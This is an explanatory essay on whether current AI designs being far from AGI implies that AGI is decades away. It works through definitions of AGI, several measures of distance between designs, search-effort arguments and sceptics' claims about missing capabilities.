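# Does the distance between current AI and general intelligence mean that AGI is far off?

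## The argument that AGI is far off because current AI is unlike it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can do. People disagree about when it will exist. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) compares two guesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, while economists such as William Nordhaus thought more than a century might remain.

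One popular argument that AGI is far off starts from how current systems work. AlphaGo plays a board game, GPT-style models predict text, and diffusion models turn noise into pictures. According to the argument, a general intelligence would need quite different machinery, so AGI must be decades away. Many people agree about the machinery but reject the conclusion, because they think the missing piece could be one or two ideas that somebody finds soon.

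An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives, and a phrase like "decades away" usually refers only to the median. Erdil's essay for the research group Epoch AI gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, but also a chance of around 30% that this would happen within ten years.

### Where the finish line stands

The definition of AGI above is loose enough that people set different standards for meeting it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets a low one. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because that year's large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text, could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is separate from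 skill, so the first LLMs counted as general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is narrow despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much higher standard. To meet it, a system must match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, as measured by tests adapted from those psychologists wrote for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst deficits. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system must match the adult in every domain, so a good average would not be enough. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also measures machines against a taxonomy of human cognition. It builds on an earlier DeepMind framework that treats intelligence as a continuum with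 stages.

Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet; it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. This requirement defines AGI partly by how it learns, so an LLM that did every office job on Earth would still not qualify. The claim that current AI is far from AGI in design then becomes true almost by definition, and it no longer helps much in predicting when office jobs will change.

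After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one. AGI arrives about twenty years later by Erdil's standard, the automation of all remote work, than by Agüera y Arcas's, even if everyone agrees about how the machines work.

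### Recipes and trained models

The word "design" needs the same care. The design space is the set of all possible AI programs, arranged so that similar programs are close together and dissimilar ones are far apart. Measuring that distance is hard, but at least two parts of an AI system might be near to AGI or far from it.

People write the recipe, which consists of the network's architecture, the training method and the plan for the data. Running the recipe produces the trained model, a network with billions of learned numbers, called weights, that no person chose. *K2-Horizon* is a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and the *K2-Horizon* report (2026) lists the recipe and the weights separately. The training code and 21.6 terabytes of training data belong to the recipe. The weights of the largest model take up another 758 gigabytes.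 Four of the six models had the same initial training recipe and the same 22 trillion tokens of data (a token is a word or a piece of one), and became four different trained models.

The claim that current AI is unlike AGI may mean that the recipe for producing neural networks is wrong, or that the resulting networks work in the wrong way internally. A small change to the recipe can, in principle, produce a network that works very differently.

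The software around a trained model counts too. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society. Anyone who had judged the distance from the lower figure would have put a good deal of it in the wrong place. (ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.)

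### How the three usual examples work

Go has around 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, so no computer can search it exhaustively. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the training. A policy network, which assigns a probability to each move, first learned to imitate expert human players. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted its weights to make winning moves more likely. This method, which adjusts a system according to the reward its actions earn, is called reinforcement learning. A value network learned to predict the result of the game from a given position.

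During a game, the program combined the policy and value networks in a tree search. Guided by the policy network, it followed a promising line of moves and added a new position at the end. It scored that position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game, then used the score to update its evaluation of every move in the line. By repeating these steps, it built a partial tree of the game, concentrated on the most promising moves.

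AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It was first trained on 30 million positions from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to output both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. After each game the program plays against itself, training adjusts the estimate toward the actual result and the probabilities toward the moves that the search ranked highest. Because the search improves on the network's first guess, this training improves the network, which gives the next search a better starting point. DeepMind then applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, its program AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for its opponent, the conventional engine Stockfish,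 according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

GPT-style models are first trained to predict the next token in a text. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen text, including long documents and records of AI agents at work. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or an isolated computer, a verifier scores the outcome, and training makes successful actions more likely. The developers trained five specialists this way, for search, tool use, scientific reasoning and two other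 domains, and merged their weights into one model. The underlying architecture is the transformer, which dates from 2017.

Diffusion models come from an idea in statistical physics. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, proposed destroying the structure in data slowly, step by step, and training a model to reverse the process. In the version that *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) sets out, each step shrinks the image slightly and adds random noise:

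x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_t is the image after *t* steps, ε is fresh noise, and β_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much noise to add. After enough steps only noise remains. The network takes a noisy image and the step number as input and learns to estimate the noise in the image. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time.

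People understandably doubt that these systems are close to general intelligence. AlphaGo only plays Go, and image diffusion models only make pictures. GPT-style models are the contested case, and they have been adopting methods from the other two families, so an argument that treats the three as fixed and separate designs is already a little out of date. The reinforcement learning in *K2-Horizon* rewards outcomes, as AlphaGo's did, and its developers added small diffusion components that speed up text generation by as much as 2.2 times.

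### The argument, step by step

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Current systems are far from AGI in design.
2. What is far in design takes long to reach.
3. So AGI is far off.

If both premises hold, the conclusion follows. Most people who argue this way defend step 1 and leave step 2 unstated. The blogger Scott Alexander, an opponent of the argument, gives its everyday form in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), which is that LLMs can never be AGI, that AGI needs a "new paradigm", and that AGI is therefore too distant to worry about. (A paradigm is a family of recipes that share a basic approach, such as deep learning.) The software engineer Steve Newman makes the inference more carefully in his essay *AI is Racing Forward* (late 2024).

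Newman wrote that "AI has not been plateauing; but AGI is not near at hand," and compared the field to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which moves fast but has a very long way to go. As evidence, Newman listed jobs that nobody could yet hand to an AI, such as managing a room full of third-graders or writing a tightly plotted novel. Newman thought that people overlook such jobs because AI is not even a candidate for them. Similarly, a robot that won Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing might look set to win every other event until someone noticed that it had never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate, and that it ran entirely on preprogrammed plans.

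That is evidence about what systems can do, and it bears on design only indirectly, by suggesting that some machinery is missing. Newman argues directly from design in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. The human genome holds a few billion bits of information, and evolution has ruthlessly optimised most of the decisions they record. The procedures for training neural networks are crude by comparison. Newman grants that the scale of computing power and data makes up for some of the crudeness, but the argument provides no way to estimate how much.

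Newman also gave an argument for step 2. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that could sustain a long chain of reasoning, came from a new training approach rather than from making earlier models bigger. More such breakthroughs may be necessary, and researchers may not know what the next one has to fix until they reach the limits of the current method. If obstacles become apparent only one at a time, nobody can work on them in parallel, and the delays add up. This is probably the best reason to believe step 2, though Newman called the evidence suggestive, not proof. But the example doesn't support a delay of decades. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and o1 about eighteen months later, so even four more breakthroughs in a row at that pace would take only six years.

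### Denying the distance, or denying the wait

Critics attack the argument in two places, and the two attacks rest on opposite views of current AI.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, denies step 1. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Wang concluded that the gaps keeping AI from surpassing people in every field "are no longer intelligence" but know-how in particular fields, plumbing and experimentation, as Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving*. If he is right, the design needed for AGI already exists.

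Agüera y Arcas reaches a similar conclusion by considering language. He argues that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this seemingly narrow task gains a much broader capacity. Musser objects that human language is separate from other abilities, since people with brain damage can lose their speech and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If that is right, a system can be very unlike the human brain and still be close to AGI, so a list of differences between LLMs and brains does not establish step 1.

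Defenders of step 1 quickly answered the Riemann proof. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, compared it in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat that did not generalise to much else. His two main reasons were that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work throughout, and that it depended on the proof checker Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. The first reason is weaker. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that two months earlier, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof. The second reason is stronger, because reinforcement learning with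 a verifier needs something to verify, and a business negotiation or a biology experiment has no equivalent of Lean.

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, complaining that a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, while billions of hours of data have not produced a car that can drive itself anywhere. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training first. LeCun's complaint is about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs. Sample efficiency depends on the recipe, so his example is closer to evidence about design than most such examples are. But in these remarks LeCun and Marcus were defending only step 1, and neither said that AGI is decades away.

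Thane Ruthenis accepts step 1 but rejects the conclusion usually drawn from it. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis's essay on whether reassuring findings about LLMs carry over to AGI, puts LLMs and AGI in different classes of system. It argues that developers could scale LLMs up a thousandfold and still not get an agent that plans and pursues goals as people do. But the essay also imagines a researcher who notices a limitation in the architecture and finds a "tweak" that removes it. The team scales up the new version, still thinking of it as an LLM with a small change, and training produces an AGI. Step 2 fails because researchers search by changing the recipe for building a model, and in this story the old and new recipes are close together even though the trained models are far apart.

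The story shows that step 2 does not always hold, but not that the tweak exists, and Ruthenis gave no date for it. The record since is mixed. Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) still held that LLMs would not lead to AGI, and also expected their abilities to level off, which they have not done. The 2023 essay had said that LLMs would never autonomously invent whole new fields of science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a new field, but it is closer to one than the essay would have led readers to expect.

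Alexander makes a similar argument but draws more on the history of AI. Supposing that AGI needs a new paradigm, he asks how different it would have to be from existing ones. He arranges the landmarks of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017, and asks where the branch leading to AGI would split off. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from within deep learning, though not from LLMs. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. So even prominent sceptics expect AGI to build on a good part of existing AI. Alexander reckons that advances on the scale of deep learning or the transformer are recent enough to give at least a 25% chance of another within three to five years. A follower of Newman can reply that past successes do not show how many more such advances AGI requires, and Alexander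 does not give a number in his essay.

Wang and Ruthenis cannot both be right about LLMs, but a forecaster does not have to choose between them. Let *p* be the probability that current methods suffice, *a* the chance of AGI within ten years if they do, and *b* the chance if they do not. The overall chance is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. For someone who is 80% sure that current methods fall short, *p* is 0.2. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.25, the overall chance is 0.32. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that confidence in step 1 yields a late date only if *b* is small, and step 2 is needed to establish that.

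### Why "close" does not mean "soon"

The opposite inference has the same flaw. Many people reason that AI has come a long way in five years and has little distance left to go, so AGI must be near. Erdil treats this as an extrapolation and asks which trend it extends. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. Extrapolating from labour's share of American income would give a forecast of a century or longer. Erdil prefers to use revenue, and estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year in wages. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but would take centuries if it kept to the linear trend it had followed since early 2023, and Erdil's forecast lies between the two.

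A second calculation concerns computing power. Erdil expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computation as the people whose work it takes over, and he estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10^24. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, some two thousand times less. Neither calculation depends on a missing idea. Even if a laboratory already knew how to build AGI, the world could still be many years from having enough chips.

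The figures date from April 2025, and they depend heavily on the choice of milestone. Automating all remote work requires enough hardware to do everyone's job. If AGI is defined as a system that *can* do the full range of intellectual work, one such system would be enough, and a laboratory might train it long before anyone could afford to run it in every office.

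## What distance between two AI designs can mean

Step 2 of the argument claims that what is far in design takes long to reach. This requires a measure of distance that is related to time, but people who call AGI far away rarely give a unit. They could mean the number of edits to the code, the information needed to get from one program to the other, the number of separate insights, the effort of the search, or the gap in performance. These five measures can give very different distances for the same pair of programs. The move from recurrent networks to transformers is a good test case because both designs are public and nobody disputes the dates.

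A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time. Each token updates the hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that has to summarise everything read so far. A transformer instead keeps a record of every earlier token. At each position, an operation called attention scores how relevant each earlier token is and averages their records, weighted by those scores.

### Lines of code

The simplest measure is the number of lines of code a programmer would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one design into the other. Andrej Karpathy's *makemore* (2022), a single file of teaching code that learns from a list of 32,000 names and makes up new ones, includes both a plain recurrent network and a transformer. The recurrent network takes about 60 lines and the transformer about 110, and the code that generates names works with either. The central difference is even smaller, since the recurrent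 network updates its hidden state in two lines and the transformer computes attention in four.

The count depends a good deal on who wrote the code, and how. Karpathy also published a stand-alone program for each network. The recurrent one, *Minimal character-level language model with a Vanilla Recurrent Neural Network, in Python/numpy*, is a little over 100 lines long, according to *Understanding how to implement a character based RNN language model*. The transformer, which Karpathy presented in *microgpt* in February 2026, is 200 lines long. The two files share almost no lines, but much of the difference is unrelated to attention. For example, Karpathy worked out the derivatives by hand in the older program, while the newer one calculates them automatically.

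The line count is no guide to how long a new design takes to discover. Anyone could type 110 lines in an afternoon, but the field took seven years to get from the recurrent language model that *makemore* follows (2010) to the transformer (2017).

The field also hasn't kept moving in one direction. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of them carry a fixed-size state, as a recurrent network does, and only the other 24 look back over the whole text. In this respect K3 is closer to recurrent networks than the 2017 transformer was, even though it was released nine years later.

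### Missing information

A more principled measure ignores how anyone happened to write the code. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *y* when it has *x* as its input:

K(y|x) = min { l(p) : U(p, x) = y }

Here l(p) is the length of the program *p*, and U is a fixed general-purpose computer that runs *p* on *x*. If *x* is the code for a recurrent network and *y* the code for a transformer, K(y|x) is the size of the smallest patch that turns the first into the second. It is not strictly a distance, because it depends on which program you start from. A very short instruction can erase a program, but rebuilding it from a blank file takes all the information it contained.

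The transformer code in *makemore* gives a rough upper limit. It is about 5,000 characters long, or 40,000 bits, and ordinary compression software would probably reduce it to around 15,000 bits. The true figure is presumably lower, but no program can compute K in general. If one could, someone could write a short program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. That program might be a few thousand bits long. But by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so a program that computes K cannot exist. Schmidhuber (2002) describes the Solomonoff–Levin measure of simplicity, which is closely related to K, as noncomputable too.

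The result also depends on what comes with *x*. Karpathy notes in a comment that PyTorch, the software library behind *makemore*, has an attention module, which a programmer could call instead of writing one. If *x* includes today's PyTorch, a large part of the patch shrinks to about a line. No library had such a module in 2010. By this measure, then, the transformer moved closer to the recurrent network after people had found it, so the shorter distance could not have helped anyone forecast the discovery. Mathematicians usually disregard such effects because switching programming languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could be larger than a patch this small.

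### Insights and test scores

Counting insights is closer to how researchers talk. The transformer in *makemore* looks four or five insights away from the recurrent network of 2010: attention, a way to mark each token's position, connections that add a layer's input back to its output, and a method of keeping the numbers in a reasonable range. It looks more like one insight away from the best systems of 2016. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and the remaining insight was that attention could work without the recurrence.

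*makemore* includes an intermediate design, a module that averages all the earlier characters with equal weights. Karpathy remarks that it "looks suspiciously like" attention. Replacing the equal weights with learned ones could count as an insight or as an adjustment, and the code doesn't show which. Estimating when AGI will arrive from a count of insights also requires a rule for counting them and an estimate of how often they occur.

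The gap in performance is the difference between two systems' scores on a test. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, reported that it beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. By that measure the step was modest, but within a few years nearly every leading language model was a transformer.

The measure can also err in the other direction. *microgpt* follows the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with three small simplifications. GPT-2 could write whole paragraphs, while *microgpt* makes up names like "vialan" and "karai". Most of that gap comes from size and data. GPT-2 has 1.6 billion weights, and *microgpt* has 4,192. Two systems with equal scores may also have different designs. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that the testing firm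 Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The result would have been the same whether or not the American models had K3's mixture of layers.

### Blind search

Search effort is the number of candidates someone has to try before one succeeds, multiplied by the work needed to try each. It is the only one of the five measures whose definition includes work. The classic result about search effort, by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, concerns problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check.

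Levin's method runs every possible program side by side, and gives a program of length *l* the fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Whenever a program produces an answer, the method checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. If some program *p* finds the answer in time *t*, including the time for the check, then

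total time ≤ 2^l(p) · t

as Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains. A simpler version puts the programs in a numbered list. It runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second step that is left over, and so on, which produces the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Each place further down the list halves a program's share of the time.

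Levin recalls noticing that a construction of this kind is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any search problem. But that constant is 2^l(p), which can be enormous. Hutter warns that in the usual mathematical notation, even a factor of 10^42 counts as a constant.

Suppose a recipe for AGI is missing 20 bits. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to fill them in. For 40 missing bits there are about a trillion, so doubling the distance squares the number of candidates. If each test takes an hour on one machine, a laboratory with 10,000 machines could test the million in about four days and the trillion in about 12,500 years. Under blind search, a more distant design therefore takes exponentially longer to find, which strongly supports step 2.

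But 20 bits is very little, less than three characters of text. The patch from recurrent network to transformer came to perhaps 15,000 bits after compression, so the number of candidates in a blind search would have over 4,500 digits. Even if the true complexity were only 1,000 bits, the number would have about 300 digits. Researchers took seven years, so they cannot have been searching blindly, and a law about blind search doesn't describe what they did.

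### What feedback and theory do to the search

A lock with 40 switches, each either up or down, has about a trillion settings. If the lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, a burglar can set the switches one at a time and needs at most 40 tries, even though the distance in bits is the same as without the clicks.

Research usually gives some feedback on partial solutions, but not on every correct step. Suppose two ideas are missing, each worth 20 bits, which means finding it among about a million candidates. If each idea improves the system on its own, researchers can look for them separately and have about two million candidates to try. If neither helps without the other, they have about a trillion pairs to try. For *k* ideas of *b* bits each, the number of candidates is k · 2^b in the first case and 2^(kb) in the second. This is why the number of missing insights is hard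 to convert into years.

Neural networks learn from feedback that shows whether small changes help. At each training step, *microgpt* calculates whether a small increase in each of its 4,192 weights would raise or lower the prediction error. In Karpathy's run, 1,000 steps reduced the error from about 3.3, the level of random guessing, to about 2.37. A blind search would have 2^4,192 combinations to consider even if each weight could take only two values.

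Researchers looking for a better *recipe* don't have a slope for every line of code. They do have test scores, and these improved on the way to the transformer, because attention helped recurrent networks before anyone removed the recurrence. A defender of step 2 can fairly answer that scores sometimes mislead. An idea may help only in a very large model, or only together with another idea that nobody has tried, and small experiments would then reject it. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the missing piece of AGI is like that, but if it is, the search could be much closer to blind than the transformer's history suggests.

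Theory helps by ruling out candidates without testing them. A theory that excludes all but one in a thousand saves about ten bits, which reduces a trillion candidates to a billion. Hutter's own algorithm takes this idea to its limit by searching for mathematical proofs that a program is both correct and fast. It runs the fastest such program it has found so far, and on large enough problems takes roughly five times as long as the best program that has such a proof. This avoids Levin's enormous multiplier but adds a delay that roughly doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof.

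Hutter also concedes that the theorem is no help with "poorly specified problems". Levin's method has a similar limitation, since it needs a quick way to check whether an answer is right. The problem of building AGI currently meets neither requirement, because people disagree about which systems would qualify, and testing a candidate recipe properly may require training a large model first.

### Short recipes and very large models

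The size of a finished AI system can be a misleading guide to how much remains to be discovered. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. The code for *microgpt*, which Karpathy describes as the full algorithm with only efficiency left out, takes up about 10 kilobytes, so the trained model is about 140 million times larger.

This comparison makes the recipe look somewhat simpler than it is. K3 has 896 expert subnetworks, 16 of which it uses for any one token, and a separate component for images. Moonshot must also have needed a lot of software to train it across many chips, and choosing the data takes work. But a recipe of a million lines, at 50 characters a line, would still be 28,000 times smaller than the weights.

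The rest comes from data and computation. Karpathy's code for *microgpt* fixes the starting point of its random numbers, so anyone who runs it in the same way on the same names should get the same weights. The 4,192 weights take up about 268,000 bits when stored as ordinary 64-bit numbers, while the script that produces them is about 80,000 bits long. Given the list of names, the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained model is therefore no greater than the length of the script. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the running time needed to produce the weights from the script.

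Changing the random seed from 42 to 43 edits one character of the training recipe but would change practically every weight in the trained model. Comparing trained models weight by weight can therefore make two nearly identical recipes look far apart. The recipe is what matters for step 2, because researchers have to find it.

### The genome as an upper limit

Estimates of how long a recipe for general intelligence must be are usually based on the human genome. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the whole genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A fertilised egg can grow into a person with general intelligence, so in some sense at least one recipe fits into 750 megabytes. The shortest recipe could be far shorter, because the genome also specifies the rest of the body and there was no evolutionary pressure to make it compact.

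The bound is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence must require a program too large for people to write. *microgpt* is some 75,000 times shorter than the genome, so a program could be much longer than *microgpt* and still fit within the bound. But Newman drew the opposite lesson from the same few billion bits, that current training methods are crude by comparison. Both uses are legitimate, because the bound limits only the length of the recipe, and two recipes of equal length can have completely different contents.

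It also leaves out much of what makes a person intelligent. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and the cell depends on chemistry that a programmer would have to simulate or replace. In the notation above, the bound on K(y|x) assumes that *x* already includes a living cell. A child then spends about twenty years absorbing language and culture from other people, none of which is in the genome, and the brain does an enormous amount of computation during that time.

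The largest omission is the search needed to find the design. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and it had feedback throughout, since every intermediate animal had to survive. Human researchers might search faster, because they can reason about a design and copy one another's ideas, or slower, because they have had far fewer trials, and the length of the genome doesn't show which.

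### An unknown target, and perhaps many

Recurrent networks and transformers can be compared directly because both exist. No AGI exists yet, so researchers can measure how far the field has moved from its starting point, but not how far it still is from AGI. The most obvious substitute, the human brain, is imperfect because nobody has a specification of it that could be compared with a training script, and because an AGI might not resemble it.

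There may also be many designs that would produce general intelligence. In chess, two very different designs worked. AlphaZero used what it had learned from training to choose which positions to examine, while Stockfish examined hundreds of times as many, and both were far stronger than any human player. Someone in 1990 who assumed that a champion chess program must work like a human grandmaster would have measured the distance to a design that wasn't necessary.

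If A is the set of all designs that would count as AGI, the distance that matters is the one to the nearest member:

D(x) = min over y in A of d(x, y)

where *d* is whichever measure one has chosen and *x* is the best current design. A critic who shows that LLMs differ greatly from brains has estimated the distance to a single member of A, and D could be much smaller. Numbers help too. If 1,000 of the trillion candidates in a 40-bit search would work, a blind searcher needs about a billion tries to hit one of them.

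A stricter definition of AGI removes members from A, so D either stays the same or grows. Bach requires an intelligent system to be compact and to learn from little data. This requirement excludes designs that others would accept and accounts for part of the distance that Bach sees.

Having many targets doesn't guarantee that one of them is nearby, though. They might all share a feature that current AI lacks, such as the ability to keep learning from experience after training and retain what it learns. Every member of A would then be separated from current AI by the same gap, and the number of members would hardly matter. Evidence of such a shared feature would support the case that AGI is distant more strongly than any list of differences between LLMs and brains.

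### What step 2 would have to rest on

Search effort is the one measure that could support step 2 directly, because it converts into time by simple division:

years ≈ (candidates to try × cost of each test) / (testing capacity per year)

To fill in the top line, a forecaster would have to know how many bits the nearest workable recipe still lacks, how many of those existing theory already supplies, and whether a partly correct recipe scores better than a wrong one. The amount of missing information indicates how much search is needed only when there is no feedback, and the transformer's history suggests that there often is some. A count of missing insights could also help if the forecaster knew how quickly insights arrive, but a count of lines of code would not. A performance gap can yield a date if it is closing at a steady rate, but that forecast depends on the trend rather than on any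 claim about design.

The formula's denominator, the number of tests per year, is easier to observe than its numerator. It grows with more chips and more researchers, human or artificial, so the same distance in design can take fewer years to cover than it would have a decade ago. Under blind search, a thousandfold increase in testing makes up for about ten missing bits. For the laboratory with 10,000 machines, that would cut the 40-bit search from 12,500 years to about 12.5, but a 100-bit search would still take far longer than the age of the universe.

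## Whether current systems lack what general intelligence needs

Current systems would be far from AGI in design if they lacked something every general intelligence needs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six candidates: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. According to the essay, LLMs have made no progress on any of them.

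Other sceptics' lists overlap with this one. They most often include forming new concepts, learning from little data, retaining new learning after training has ended, staying on track during long tasks, and acting in the physical world. A poor score on any of these might only mean that nobody has trained a system for it yet. It supports step 1 if something in the recipe causes the failure and more training of the same kind would not fix it.

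### The argument that ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) gives a general reason to expect such failures. By AGI he means a system that could change the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out. That is a stricter standard than doing office jobs. He thinks the first AGI will combine a number of significant ideas about intelligence, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error). A program doesn't contain such ideas by accident, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that current recipes contain most of the ideas required.

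When people tell Benson-Tilsen, as they sometimes do, that nothing now stands in the way of AGI, he replies that a lack of obstacles isn't enough to produce it, just as it isn't enough to make a bridge hold weight. Others say that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as self-play. AlphaZero already learned by playing against itself, but the first useful version of an idea is rarely the most powerful one. Benson-Tilsen thinks that the self-play of evolution, or of children, has far more structure than a game against a copy of oneself.

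In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a July 2025 debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen argued that people select recipes using narrower feedback than evolution did. Evolution selected genetic changes by how the whole organism fared, so a change that improved an animal's thinking over twenty years could spread as well as one that quickened a reflex. Deep learning gets most of its feedback from single attempts at short tasks. Researchers also test their ideas in small training runs before paying for a large one, so they mostly notice what small runs can reveal. Benson-Tilsen grants that this quick feedback is a huge advantage, and he expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. But he also expects lopsided systems along the way, strong at tasks that are short and easy to score and weak at those that take months or years to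 show results.

This is a better argument than most lists of failures because it starts from how people develop AI and predicts a specific pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work would produce AGI by 2030 at under 4%, and understood Demski to put the chance of AGI by then at 60%. Yet Demski agreed that general intelligence needs several ideas that a computer doesn't contain by default. He disagreed that AGI is therefore probably a long way off, because the same reasoning would imply that bridges are a long way off even in a country full of people trying to build one.

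Another participant, Mateusz, compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a plausible fix for each shortcoming that Benson-Tilsen named but should expect further shortcomings that nobody had named yet. Demski answered that researchers who are trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again. This is a good reason to think they will eventually succeed, but a weaker reason to think they will do so by 2030, since each failed attempt takes time.

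### A stock of learned routines

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis proposes a mechanism for the missing part. An LLM told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj will answer 2, although that string has almost certainly never been a variable in its training data. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a routine for reading variables, with blanks for the name and the value that the prompt fills in. A more abstract routine for solving arithmetic equations uses this one. Above that is a routine for solving equations in general, and above that, one for mathematical reasoning, with parallel branches for physics, philosophy and literary analysis.

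A prompt picks out the relevant routines and supplies the details. There are so many possible combinations that the model can respond sensibly to nearly anything. But only training can create a new routine, so the finished model can adapt only in ways that training has prepared. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to handle a new kind of problem. Ruthenis argues that LLMs have a great deal of crystallized intelligence but no fluid intelligence.

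On this view, a system either has general intelligence or it doesn't. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. A system that falls just short of Turing completeness cannot make up the difference with more features, and likewise an LLM could not become general by learning more routines.

This view is hard to test. Ruthenis concedes that the stock of routines covers practically every abstraction people have come up with, which makes it very difficult to find a problem outside it. In most conversations, a system with a nearly complete stock of routines would look the same as one with real generality.

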